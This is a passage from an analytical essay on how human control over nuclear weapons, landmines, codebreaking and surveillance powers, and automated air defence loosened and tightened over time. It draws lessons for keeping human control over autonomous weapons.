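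Human control over nuclear weapons recovered slowly and incompletely. Crews of American missile submarines could launch without a code from outside until the 1990s, and some of the advance authority seems to have lasted into the 1980s. Even so, within a few years of the low point, the United States had brought a weapon of enormous military value under closer human control without having to give up any warheads.

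Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the American and Chinese leaders had said so together. The statement included no way to verify compliance, and it did not cover software that might warn of an attack or recommend a response. A president with less than ten minutes to judge a computer's warning would still make the decision, but would hardly have meaningful control over it.

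### Landmines: the closest precedent

Armies laid hundreds of millions of mines in the Second World War, by common estimates. Most were meant for tanks. Anti-personnel mines spread partly because they stopped enemy engineers from digging up the anti-tank mines. In the 1960s American aircraft began scattering small mines over Southeast Asia, and Soviet aircraft later did the same in Afghanistan, so often nobody knew exactly where the mines lay. By 1997 probably more than a hundred million mines were in the ground, according to the Norwegian Nobel Committee. The UN human rights office reported in June 2026 that some mines from the two World Wars are still there (Global Issues, *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty*, 2026).

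Governments first tried to limit mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any state could block an agreement. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada bypassed that process. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference of 50 states by inviting them back to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a finished ban. Campaigners, who had been organising internationally since 1992, worked alongside a group of small and middle powers. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, and it took effect on 1 March 1999.

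The Ottawa treaty forbids its members to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", and it allows no reservations. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. A member can leave with six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

The effects are large and fairly well documented. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists 94 states that have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and 12 countries that still make mines or refuse to rule out making them. More than 50 had made them at some point. Global Rift reports that the number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the British mine-clearing charity MAG, gives a higher count of at least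 65 states and areas with suspected or confirmed contamination.

It is harder to say how much of this the treaty caused. The countries that joined first were often those that needed mines least, and the end of the Cold War had already removed much of the need for them in Europe. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, joined only in 2012. Myanmar never joined, and its army has laid mines every year since the campaign began publishing its reports in 1999. But the United States, which also stayed out, used them in only one incident after that, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

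Recent casualties show the limits of banning one type of weapon. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and about 84% of them were civilians. That figure includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, which the mine ban treaty does not cover. In 2024, improvised mines, mostly the work of armed groups, caused more casualties than factory-made anti-personnel mines. Syria's total rose by more than half in 2025 because people were returning home after the war, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

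#### The withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Lebanon has joined, and the treaty now has 162 members. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

The armed forces of Latvia, Estonia and Finland had not been asking to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that the commander of Latvia's forces said in January 2024 that modern weapons did the job better and that mines took too many people to watch over. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country had no current need to leave. Finland's forces had written in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a critical capability. Yet in March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended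 leaving, so that their forces would have "flexibility and freedom of choice". The campaign wants to save the treaty and has an interest in quoting these officers, but the statements are real. Bode and Huelss expect norms to erode from below, through daily practice, whereas here politicians dropped a stated norm before their soldiers had laid a mine.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was at war. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty does not allow suspension, and the other members rejected the move at their meeting that December. Ukraine had already received anti-personnel mines from the United States in late 2024, and the campaign's researchers have since found that the country uses them. Russia, which never joined, has used anti-personnel mines extensively since 2022.

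American policy has changed with the party in the White House. According to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*, Barack Obama and Biden gave up using the mines everywhere except Korea, while Donald Trump, in his first term, let commanders anywhere in the world use types that disable themselves. He has done so again in his second term. The Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon is now called, issued a memo on 2 December 2025 that lets regional combatant commanders approve these mines with no geographic limit and tell the secretary afterwards. Every mine must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days. The memo also allows the services to buy systems that soldiers switch on remotely when a threat appears and switch off when it passes, which would restore some of the human control lost with mines.

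These are interim rules. The secretary wanted recommendations for a permanent policy within 90 days, but in April 2026, in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch was still asking what the policy was. It also asked about reports that American aircraft scattered anti-vehicle mines near Iranian villages in March. The Ottawa treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, but the same system can scatter anti-personnel mines.

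### What made restraint possible

Restraint was easiest when the weapon had little military value. By 1918 masks had made gas less effective, and it slowed attackers as well as defenders. A 1996 ICRC review of wars since 1940 found that anti-personnel mines had rarely, if ever, decided the outcome. Autonomous targeting, by contrast, is most useful when radios are jammed and pilots are scarce, the conditions in which many armies now expect to fight. The Baltic withdrawals from the mine ban treaty also show that governments can decide they want even a modestly useful weapon once a threat is close enough.

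Nuclear weapons did not follow this rule. The locks on them worked because they left the weapon as powerful as before and acted before launch, when the crew could still receive a code. A rule that a pilot must watch a drone until impact needs a radio link in the last seconds, when the enemy will be trying to break it. Limits on the area a drone may search and the time it may fly need no link after launch, and neither does the 30-day timer in American mines. Limits of this kind probably have the best chance of surviving a war, if the nuclear case applies to drones.

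Mines and gas also had visible victims. Photographs showed lines of soldiers blinded by gas, and mine victims were often farmers and children who lost their legs years after the fighting stopped. An autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a piloted one, so campaigners may struggle to show the public an injury that only an autonomous weapon could have caused.

Verifying limits on autonomy is harder still, because autonomy may be a setting in a drone's software that a manufacturer can change overnight. Inspectors can count gas shells, and members of the Ottawa treaty can blow up their mines in front of witnesses. That treaty has no inspectors, but campaigners who collect public reports monitor it fairly well because mines are physical objects that stay where soldiers put them. Nuclear locks needed no outside check, since each government wanted them for its own reasons. Governments do have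 one selfish reason to keep control of drones, because a drone searching for its own targets may attack their own soldiers. That reason gets weaker as the software gets better at telling the two sides apart.

Leadership is the condition that could most easily be met for autonomous weapons. Great powers led on gas and presidents on nuclear locks, but middle powers and campaigners made the mine ban without the United States or Russia. The autonomous weapons talks reached a similar deadlock in November 2026, when American and Russian opposition kept a CCW conference from agreeing on a treaty mandate, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Willing states could write their own treaty elsewhere. The mine ban's record suggests that such a treaty would be most binding on the countries that least expect to need the weapons, though it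 might also make others more cautious, as the mine ban seems to have done with the United States.

### The readings

The table applies the readings described earlier to how freely armed forces could use each weapon. The ten-year period starts in 1918 for gas and in 1945 for the other weapons.

| | Gas | Nuclear weapons | Anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | A ban on gas shells and almost no use | No weapons | Little use |
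| Wartime peak | Routine use by all main armies in 1918 | Standing order to bomb listed cities, August 1945 | Mass use by 1945 |
| Ten years after | No use between European powers, but stocks and gas units remain | President decides, with advance authority to commanders from 1956 | Standard equipment, recently used in Korea |
| Threat at that time | Low | High | High |
| What tightened control | The taboo, fear of reply, armies' lack of interest, later inspections | Presidents' own interest, and locks | Campaigners and middle powers, after the Cold War |
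| December 2026 | Banned, with repeated breaches | Political leaders decide, and the US and China say humans must | Banned for 162 states, but five have left and Ukraine has suspended |

The retained share for gas was close to zero when measured by use between European powers, and much higher when measured by stocks and institutions. Nuclear weapons have no meaningful share, because there was no prewar baseline and peacetime control was loosest more than a decade after the bombing. The share for mines was probably near one in 1955, but by 2015 the reversal was almost complete among the treaty's members. Ukraine says that it has suspended the treaty only for the duration of the war, so the share for mines will need to be measured again when that war ends.

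## Codebreaking and surveillance powers, 1917 to 2026

Interception is easier to hide than gas or minefields, and in that respect it is closer to autonomous targeting. A government can read other people's messages for decades without outsiders noticing. The American record covers the two world wars and the years after 11 September 2001. In each emergency the government gained skill, meaning the people and machines that can collect and read messages, and access to private traffic, including that of its own citizens. What happened to the skill after the emergency differed from what happened to the access.

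### The Cipher Bureau, 1917 to 1929

The US Army had no codebreaking office when the country entered the First World War. In July 1917, Herbert Yardley, a State Department clerk who had solved his own government's codes during night shifts, became head of a new one with two civilian clerks. By November 1918 it had 151 people, according to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a history from the National Security Agency, which does this work today. Censorship laws gave the State Department access to every message carried by commercial telegraph and cable companies, and the department sent Yardley the ones it found suspicious. His office claimed to have read almost 11,000 messages in 18 months.

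The army demobilised its intercept service after the armistice, but Yardley and his superiors won approval in May 1919 for a permanent office, the Cipher Bureau. They planned for 50 civilian staff and a budget of $100,000 a year, part of it paid through vouchers that government auditors could not review. The bureau moved to a New York town house and used a real business that sold commercial code books as cover. Its great success came during the Washington naval conference of 1921, when Japan was insisting on seven tons of capital ships for every ten the Americans had. On 2 December the bureau translated a telegram that allowed the Japanese delegates to accept six if pressed. The Americans kept pressing, and Japan accepted six about a week later.

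The bureau's budget was cut despite its success. It had 14 staff during the conference and six after the cuts of 1924, so the retained share of the wartime change, measured by staff, was about 0.04 six years after the war. Its access to telegrams also shrank. The censorship laws no longer applied, and the bureau depended on what The Saturday Evening Post's *A Brief History of the NSA* (2014) calls deals with Western Union and other telegraph companies. By the mid-1920s the companies were increasingly reluctant to hand over copies.

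In 1929 Henry Stimson became secretary of state and withdrew his department's money, which was most of the bureau's income. The bureau closed on 31 October. The best-known explanation is a remark attributed to Stimson, that gentlemen do not read each other's mail. However, NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) judges that the decision was probably about money, and the army had started moving its codebreaking to another branch ten days before Stimson took office. Stimson did not deny the moral motive. He wrote in his autobiography that some practices might be necessary in war and unacceptable in peace, and when he ran the War Department during the Second World War he relied heavily on decoded messages.

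Codebreaking skill survived better than Yardley's bureau. William Friedman, the army's chief code expert, took over Yardley's files. According to NSA's *Pre-1952 Historical Timeline*, he hired three young codebreakers and a Japanese linguist in the spring of 1930. In 1940 his team solved Japan's main diplomatic cipher machine. Meanwhile, the law became more restrictive. The Communications Act of 1934 forbade people to intercept and divulge messages, with no exception for codebreakers. The reversal lasted about a decade and changed the law more than it changed practice.

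Britain, by contrast, merged its wartime codebreakers into a permanent service in 1919, and the Official Secrets Act of 1920 let ministers demand copies of overseas telegrams from the cable companies. British codebreakers had a steady supply of messages between the wars, whereas Yardley's supply depended on favours. The law was not the only difference, since Britain also had an empire to watch and handled more of the world's cable traffic. But the comparison suggests that access is easier to keep when it is legal.

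### A wartime arrangement without a law

Britain's codebreaking service had around 200 people in 1939. At the start of 1945, its wartime headquarters at Bletchley Park and the attached stations had about 9,000. The US Army's service had grown from seven people in 1930 to more than 10,000. American censors had again given the codebreakers access to cable traffic.

The two countries also merged much of their work. In May 1943 the US War Department and the British codebreaking service agreed to exchange what they learned, with Britain leading on German and Italian military traffic and the United States on Japanese. In March 1946, after the war, they signed a broader agreement to share intercepted messages, methods and results. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined later. No legislature voted on the agreement, which is still in force, and the public could not read its text until 2010.

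By a common estimate, American military codebreaking fell from about 37,000 people to fewer than 8,000 by the end of 1945, or about a fifth of its earlier size. By the mid-1950s, after the Korean War, it probably employed about as many people as at the wartime peak. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, from the Senate inquiry of 1975 and 1976, attributes the postwar expansion to the proven value of breaking enemy codes, particularly Japan's. The Soviet Union was also a new reason to expand, so the regrowth alone is weak evidence of a ratchet.

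The telegrams are stronger evidence. In August 1945 army officers asked the three main international telegraph companies to keep supplying foreign governments' messages after the war. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal in peacetime. The companies agreed anyway, provided that the attorney general personally promised to protect them from lawsuits and the government immediately began legalising the arrangement. They apparently got the promise, but Congress never passed a law. The programme, later codenamed SHAMROCK, ran until May 1975.

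The companies kept supplying telegrams for 22 years after the government's assurance to them expired. In 1947 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, told them that President Truman and his attorney general approved of the arrangement, and that the companies would face no criminal liability, at least while that administration lasted. Officials repeated this in 1949 and stressed that they could not bind later administrations. The assurance ended when Truman left office in January 1953, and the Church Committee found no evidence that the companies asked for another.

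Several features of the arrangement explain why. Hardly anyone knew about it, and the companies chose at the outset not to keep any documents, as the Church Committee heard in November 1975. A new executive would have inherited a daily routine with no file to question. Each delivery looked like the one before, so the arrangement could continue without anyone making a decision, but stopping it would have forced someone to ask whether it had been a crime. The companies also believed the government wanted only foreign targets' messages, and they never checked. In fact, RCA Global and ITT World Communications were handing over almost everything they carried. The third company, Western Union International, sorted the traffic itself and, apart from one country's messages, handed over only those of the foreign targets.

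The government then widened its use of the telegrams without a new agreement. In the early 1960s RCA and ITT moved their messages to magnetic tape, which let the government's computers search them for any name. Around the same time the National Security Agency (NSA) began keeping watch lists of Americans. In later years its analysts reviewed about 150,000 of the companies' telegrams a month. From 1958 the directive that defined the agency's work excluded "unencrypted written communications". This rule might have stopped the practice, since the phrase would seem to cover ordinary telegrams, but the NSA's position was that it meant mail. That reading was a procedural norm of the kind Bode and Huelss describe.

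The NSA also began without a statute. Truman created it in 1952 with a top secret directive, to succeed an agency that had combined the armed forces' codebreakers. More than twenty years later, its chief lawyer still held that no statute controlled, limited or defined its interception work, and that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches did not restrict that work when the purpose was foreign intelligence.

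### The Church Committee and the law of 1978

A criminal case led to the end of the programme. The Justice Department had to find out whether any agency had eavesdropped on a defendant, and in 1973 it discovered the watch lists, which the head of its criminal division had never heard of. The government dropped the prosecution. The attorney general told the NSA that the lists were of questionable legality. Lew Allen, the agency's new director, had already suspended the reports, and he then ended the practice.

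A Senate committee under Frank Church of Idaho then investigated the NSA. L. Britt Snider, the lawyer who was offered that job in January 1975, recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that he had previously worked on an inquiry into the army's domestic spying. In May the defence secretary stopped the collection of telegrams. The committee called SHAMROCK the largest government interception programme affecting Americans, far larger than the CIA's mail opening, in which officers had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters over twenty years.

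The watch lists covered fewer people but showed the change in purpose more clearly. Between 1967 and 1973, about 1,200 Americans were on lists concerning protest, foreign influence and security, and another 450 were on a list of suspected drug traffickers. The drug list alone produced about 1,900 reports. The NSA took in international calls from cities across the United States that passed through New York in order to monitor a few New York telephone booths that the drug agency could not legally tap. The CIA withdrew from the drug monitoring in 1973 because it looked like police work, and the NSA stopped a few months later for much the same reason.

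Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). To eavesdrop inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government now generally had to persuade a special secret court that there was probable cause to believe the target was a foreign power or its agent. If Congress declared war, the president could eavesdrop without the court's approval for fifteen days, which would give Congress time to write new rules. Most of what the NSA collected abroad stayed outside the Act. But Congress had required court review at home while the Cold War was still going on and the NSA was at least as capable as before.

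### After September 2001

The government did not keep to the fifteen-day rule after the attacks of September 2001. Congress never declared war, but in October President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect, without court orders, calls and emails between the United States and suspected terrorists abroad. He also authorised it to gather records of Americans' communications in bulk. Telephone companies cooperated, as the telegraph companies had in 1945. *The New York Times* revealed part of the programme in December 2005.

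This time, exposure led to a law that permitted much of what the agency had been doing. *Fact Sheet* (2021), from the conservative campaign group Citizens for Renewing America, dates the change to 2007, when Congress first passed a law codifying the programme. That law was temporary, and in 2008 Congress replaced it with section 702 of FISA and gave the companies immunity from lawsuits over their earlier help. Telegraph companies had asked for such immunity in 1945 but never securely received it.

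Under the 1978 Act, judges reviewed each target, but under section 702 they approved a set of procedures once a year, and analysts then chose the targets, who had to be foreigners outside the United States. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, estimates 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before and about 89,000 in 2013. Ruling on each target separately in 2025 would have required nearly a thousand court decisions a day. When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies keep that message too, and they could search the collection for an American's name without a warrant.

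Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the September 11 attacks, let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations. From 2006 the surveillance court interpreted it as allowing the collection of records showing who called whom, when and for how long, for nearly all American telephone calls. The public learned of this in June 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists. The documents also revealed details of surveillance under Section 702.

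The two powers then diverged. In January 2014 a government oversight board found no case in which the bulk phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. Congress let the section lapse briefly and then passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and let the NSA request particular numbers. That replacement reportedly cost about $100 million and yielded a single significant investigation, and the NSA ended it in 2019. Section 215 expired in March 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal. The older, narrower power to obtain business records remained, and section 215 could still be used for investigations already under way. By ODNI's count, the number of phone numbers, accounts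 and similar identifiers in records obtained under these remaining powers rose from 63,260 in 2024 to 268,369 in 2025.

Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal tightened some limits and loosened others. It made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026), and wrote into law the checks that the FBI had adopted on its own searches. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center who has long argued for reform, told Congress that the true number may be much higher because the FBI did not track every search. She also said that the 2024 law let the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies.

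Congress also widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include international trafficking in opioids, cocaine and similar drugs, and in April 2025 the court approved section 702 collection for that purpose. The targets are foreigners abroad, unlike the 450 Americans on the old list. Still, the NSA had given up collection for drug enforcement in 1973 because it doubted that this was its job, and Congress has since made international trafficking part of that job by statute.

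### What Congress did in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) reports that members of both parties who wanted to require a warrant for FBI access forced a ten-day extension in the middle of the night instead of a full renewal. A later extension moved the date to 12 June. By then, President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to run the intelligence agencies temporarily, which lost the renewal Democratic votes. Seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in the Senate on 5 June, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House failed to pass a shorter extension on 11 June and left for a recess.

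The law lapsed for the first time since 2008, but collection continued. The surveillance court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force run until they expire. Companies must still comply and remain protected from lawsuits. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would have to return to individual orders, roughly as in 1978.

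The lapse removed some limits along with the power, because the whole 2008 title expired, including the sections that required a court order to target Americans abroad. On 6 June two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would return the country to surveillance on executive authority, as in 2001.

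In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Republican supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress, with its Democratic majorities, took over. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted to move quickly because he expected "a very different 702" the following year. Senator Ron Wyden, who has opposed the programme for years, told Sledge (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform. More than 25 civil society groups joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation in opposing the defence bill route. By 4 December Congress had not restored the law.

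### Why some powers ended and others became law

| Power | Legal basis at first | End date in law | How the public learned of it | Evidence of usefulness | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher Bureau | None in peacetime | None | Yardley's book, 1931, after closure | Strong in 1921, weaker later | Closed in 1929 |
| SHAMROCK | Private assurances | None | Senate inquiry, 1975 | Disputed | Ended in 1975 |
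| Bulk phone records | Presidential order, then section 215 | Yes | Snowden, 2013 | Very little | Ended in 2015 |
| Section 702 | Presidential order, then statute | Yes | Press, 2005, and Snowden, 2013 | Strong, by the government's account | Three renewals, lapsed in 2026 |

Leaks and inquiries forced the government to make decisions about surveillance, but did not determine what it decided. Exposure ended SHAMROCK, while it led Congress to legalise much of the warrantless programme. Yardley's revelations prompted Congress to pass a law in 1933 against publishing material from foreign diplomatic codes. Public attention is also brief. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* suggests that the Snowden disclosures were probably the last time surveillance was a subject of national conversation.

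Usefulness comes closest to explaining the difference between the two powers that Snowden exposed, section 702 and the collection of phone records. Both were secret, reached Americans and had end dates, but only defenders of section 702 could point to results. *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702. That figure shows how much officials use the collection, but not how much they would lose if they needed individual orders. It also provides almost no evidence of the value of searching it for information about Americans, which is the disputed part. A power can look indispensable simply because agencies have built their routine around it. The phone records program was vulnerable partly because an independent board had checked its usefulness case by case.

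Courts raised awkward questions about surveillance more than they restrained it. A prosecution exposed the watch lists in 1973, and when the appeals court ruled in 2015, Congress already faced a deadline and a public argument. The secret surveillance court, whose judges saw the most, approved bulk collection of phone records for years while hearing only from the government. Courts disagree about whether searching section 702 data requires a warrant. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, and says the surveillance court has ruled four times that a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. In February 2025 a New York district court became the first to require a warrant, in a case that was on appeal in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

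A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the power lapses if politicians cannot agree. SHAMROCK also had a kind of time limit, because Truman's officials could speak only for his administration, but the program continued after the limit passed. Sections 215 and 702 ended because Congress did not act. In both cases a majority might well have accepted some version of the power, but the critics got their way because supporters had to assemble the votes to renew it.

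Deadlines also have clear weaknesses. For 18 years the deadline for section 702 led to renewals, and the 2024 renewal both widened and tightened the law. A deadline invites supporters to attach the renewal to a bill that Congress can hardly reject. Guariglia (2026) objects to this practice in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*. Existing orders continue after the law expires, but limits with the same end date expire with it. A better clause would end the power and keep the limits.

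### Skill and limits

Across the three emergencies, the skill and the legal limits followed different paths.

| | Codebreaking skill | Limits on whose messages the government could take |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 151 staff in Yardley's office | Very loose, under wartime censorship |
| 1934 | A handful of army codebreakers, plus the navy's | Tight on paper |
| 1945 | Tens of thousands of people | Very loose, under wartime censorship |
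| 1955 | A permanent agency and a five-country alliance | Tight on paper, ignored for telegrams |
| 1978 | The same, with far better computers | Tight, with a judge for each target at home |
| 2011 | Larger still | Loose, with bulk phone records and yearly approvals |
| December 2026 | Larger still | Tighter for Americans, and in doubt for foreigners' messages |

Codebreaking capacity shrank after two wars and recovered both times. Since 1945 no reform has tried to abolish it, and the Church Committee called the NSA's technology a sensitive national asset even as it described the abuses. The legal limits on surveillance loosened and tightened several times. There is therefore a ratchet after 1945 if we count only codebreakers, but perhaps not if we look only at the law. The war on terror has no agreed end, but if it ended when American troops left Afghanistan in 2021, the ten-year postwar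 assessment is due in 2031.

The same distinction applies to weapons. The armies fighting in Ukraine are unlikely to forget how to build drones that find their own targets, and their software engineers will still be there after a peace treaty. If the surveillance case is a guide, the open question is what rules will govern the use of that knowledge. Such rules can tighten long after the skill has become permanent, as they did in the United States, which took 33 years from the end of the Second World War to replace SHAMROCK with surveillance approved by a judge.

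### How far the comparison reaches

The closest parallel between interception and autonomous weapons is the shift from approving individual targets to approving rules for choosing them. Judges considered particular targets under the 1978 Act, but under section 702 they considered rules for choosing targets because there were too many to examine individually. A commander who once approved each strike and now approves an area, a time limit and a target profile has made the same shift. Defenders of the surveillance change were partly right that individual approval could not keep up with the volume. However, analysts still chose each section 702 target, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own targets.

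Most of the differences between surveillance and autonomous weapons make surveillance the more hopeful case. Almost every tightening of surveillance rules since 1975 protected Americans, who could vote, sue and complain to their senators. The warrant that reformers want would cover only searches for Americans, while the number of foreigners targeted under section 702 has almost quadrupled since 2013. The people an autonomous drone attacks are usually foreigners to the army that launched it, so the better comparison is with the foreign side of section 702, where there has been much less reversal.

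Rivalry between countries also creates more pressure to loosen limits on weapons than on surveillance. A warrant requirement may slow an FBI investigation, but a soldier who must approve an attack may lose his drone to a jammer, which gives him a strong argument against the rule. Mistakes with weapons are also harder to undo, since an agency can delete a telegram it should not have read but an army cannot reverse a wrongful killing. And the evidence comes mainly from the United States, which has an elected legislature, a free press and independent courts, so it is a poor guide to what Russia would do.

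A sunset clause could still work for autonomous weapons if it applied to a permission. A government at war could authorise attacks without human approval for one year at a time. Approval would become compulsory again unless the defence minister signed a renewal that parliament could see. In wartime the minister would almost certainly sign. The clause would matter in the first year of peace, when the permission would lapse unless a minister defended it in public. An army could build the expiry date into the weapon's software, as Kennedy's locks built the need for a code into the bomb. Without a sunset clause, the default would favour the practice already in place, as it did for the telegraph companies after 1953.

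## Radar and automatic air defence, 1940 to 2020

For more than forty years, air defence crews have had permission to let machines open fire, and that permission has no expiry date. On many warships and missile batteries, an officer can switch on an automatic mode that shoots at incoming missiles unless somebody stops it. The equipment developed from wartime radar, which at first only showed people where the enemy was.

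In the summer of 1940, British radar operators on the coast telephoned the distance and direction of approaching German aircraft to a headquarters near London. Staff there compared overlapping reports, threw out the errors and plotted the rest on a map. Controllers sent up fighters, and the pilots found the enemy and decided whether to shoot. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) judge that people kept meaningful control throughout the Second World War. Radar supplied information that was useful only because skilled staff filtered it and passed it on.

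### Guns against the flying bomb, 1944

The V-1 was a small pilotless jet that carried about a ton of explosive and flew straight at a steady height and speed. Germany launched the first ones at London on 13 June 1944. On the night of 15 June it launched 244, and British fighters, guns and balloons brought down only 33.

Alexander's *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*, an article in the Royal Air Force's journal, explains why the guns did so badly. Commanders had put them inland, on the hills of Kent, to protect their radars from German jamming. The V-1s came in at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, too high for the light guns and too low for crews to turn the mobile heavy guns by hand fast enough. Fighters could also chase a V-1 into the guns' area, and the gunners thought this lost them chances to fire. On 13 July Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's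 air defence, ordered almost 1,000 guns and 23,000 men and women to the coast, where they could make full use of three devices arriving from the United States.

Once an operator picked out a V-1 on the screen and switched the SCR-584 radar to automatic tracking, the dish kept itself pointed at the bomb and measured its distance. The M9 director, an electrical computer from Bell Labs, used those measurements to work out where the V-1 would be when a shell reached it, and motors turned the guns to that point. The Computer History Museum's *M9 Gun Director demonstration at Bell Labs* credits the design to David Parkinson, an engineer who conceived it in a dream. The proximity fuze was a tiny radio in the nose of the shell. It sent out a signal and set off the shell when the echo from the target was strong enough. With the older fuze, the crew had to estimate the range and set it in advance.

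Crews still chose which V-1 to follow, loaded the guns and gave the order to fire. The machines aimed the guns and timed the explosion. The share of V-1s that the guns destroyed, out of those they engaged, rose every week after the move:

| | Before the move | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed by guns | 10% | 17% | 24% | 27% | 40% | 55% | 60% | 74% |

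Duncan Sandys, the chairman of the committee on the V-weapons, gave the press the same series as shares of the bombs observed, so it is slightly uncertain which total the percentages refer to. It is also hard to say how much each device contributed, because the crews got the new radars, fuzes, power-driven guns and firing positions over the same few weeks. One wartime analysis estimated that the proximity fuze alone was seven times as lethal as the fuze it replaced. By August the fixed heavy guns needed 100 to 150 shells for each V-1, down from 600. The Royal Air Force's ground troops, who had light 20 mm cannon and none of the three devices, fired an estimated 412,000 rounds and destroyed seven V-1s. Time's *The Score for Robots* reports that a third of the V-1s got through the whole defence, including fighters and balloons, in the first week and 9% in the last.

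Hill's order also simplified the gunners' decision. The new gun belt ran from 10,000 yards out at sea to 5,000 yards inland, and fighters had to stay above 5,000 feet when crossing it. Inside the belt the guns could fire freely, since almost anything low and fast was bound to be a V-1. At 375 miles an hour, a V-1 crossed the belt in about 80 seconds. Hill had in effect chosen the area and the type of target beforehand, much as an officer does today by switching on an automatic mode. The crews still chose each target and when to fire, but they had little left to consider.

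NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes* describes the Bat, an American winged bomb, as the first fully automatic guided missile to succeed in combat. It steered itself to enemy ships using its own radar, but an operator in the aircraft chose the ship before releasing it. In modern terms, it had terminal guidance but was not an autonomous weapon.

### Did the war or the missile cause it?

Much of the wartime organisation disappeared. The laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that had designed the SCR-584 closed at the end of 1945. Britain's Anti-Aircraft Command had 250,000 men and women during the war. The government disbanded it in 1955, when its guns had little chance against fast, high-flying jets.

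Wartime knowledge of automatic control lasted better. In *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, Mindell (1996) follows several wartime specialists in the field into the age of computers, including Jay Forrester, who built an early computer at MIT. He argues that their ideas led by various routes to the large command systems of the nuclear standoff. In *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, Volmar (2019) traces automated air defence to two post-war laboratories, Watson and Cambridge. The Cambridge laboratory hired people from the MIT laboratory that was closing.

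The main result of this work was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which the US Air Force began after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. The first centre opened in 1958. Its computer, based on Forrester's, combined reports from many radars and showed the tracks on screens. An operator pointed a light-sensitive pistol at a track to get information about it, decided whether it was hostile and assigned a fighter or missile to it. The computer then calculated an interception course and could steer the fighter's autopilot by radio. People made every decision to attack. By the time the network was complete, in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union had ballistic missiles that SAGE could not stop.

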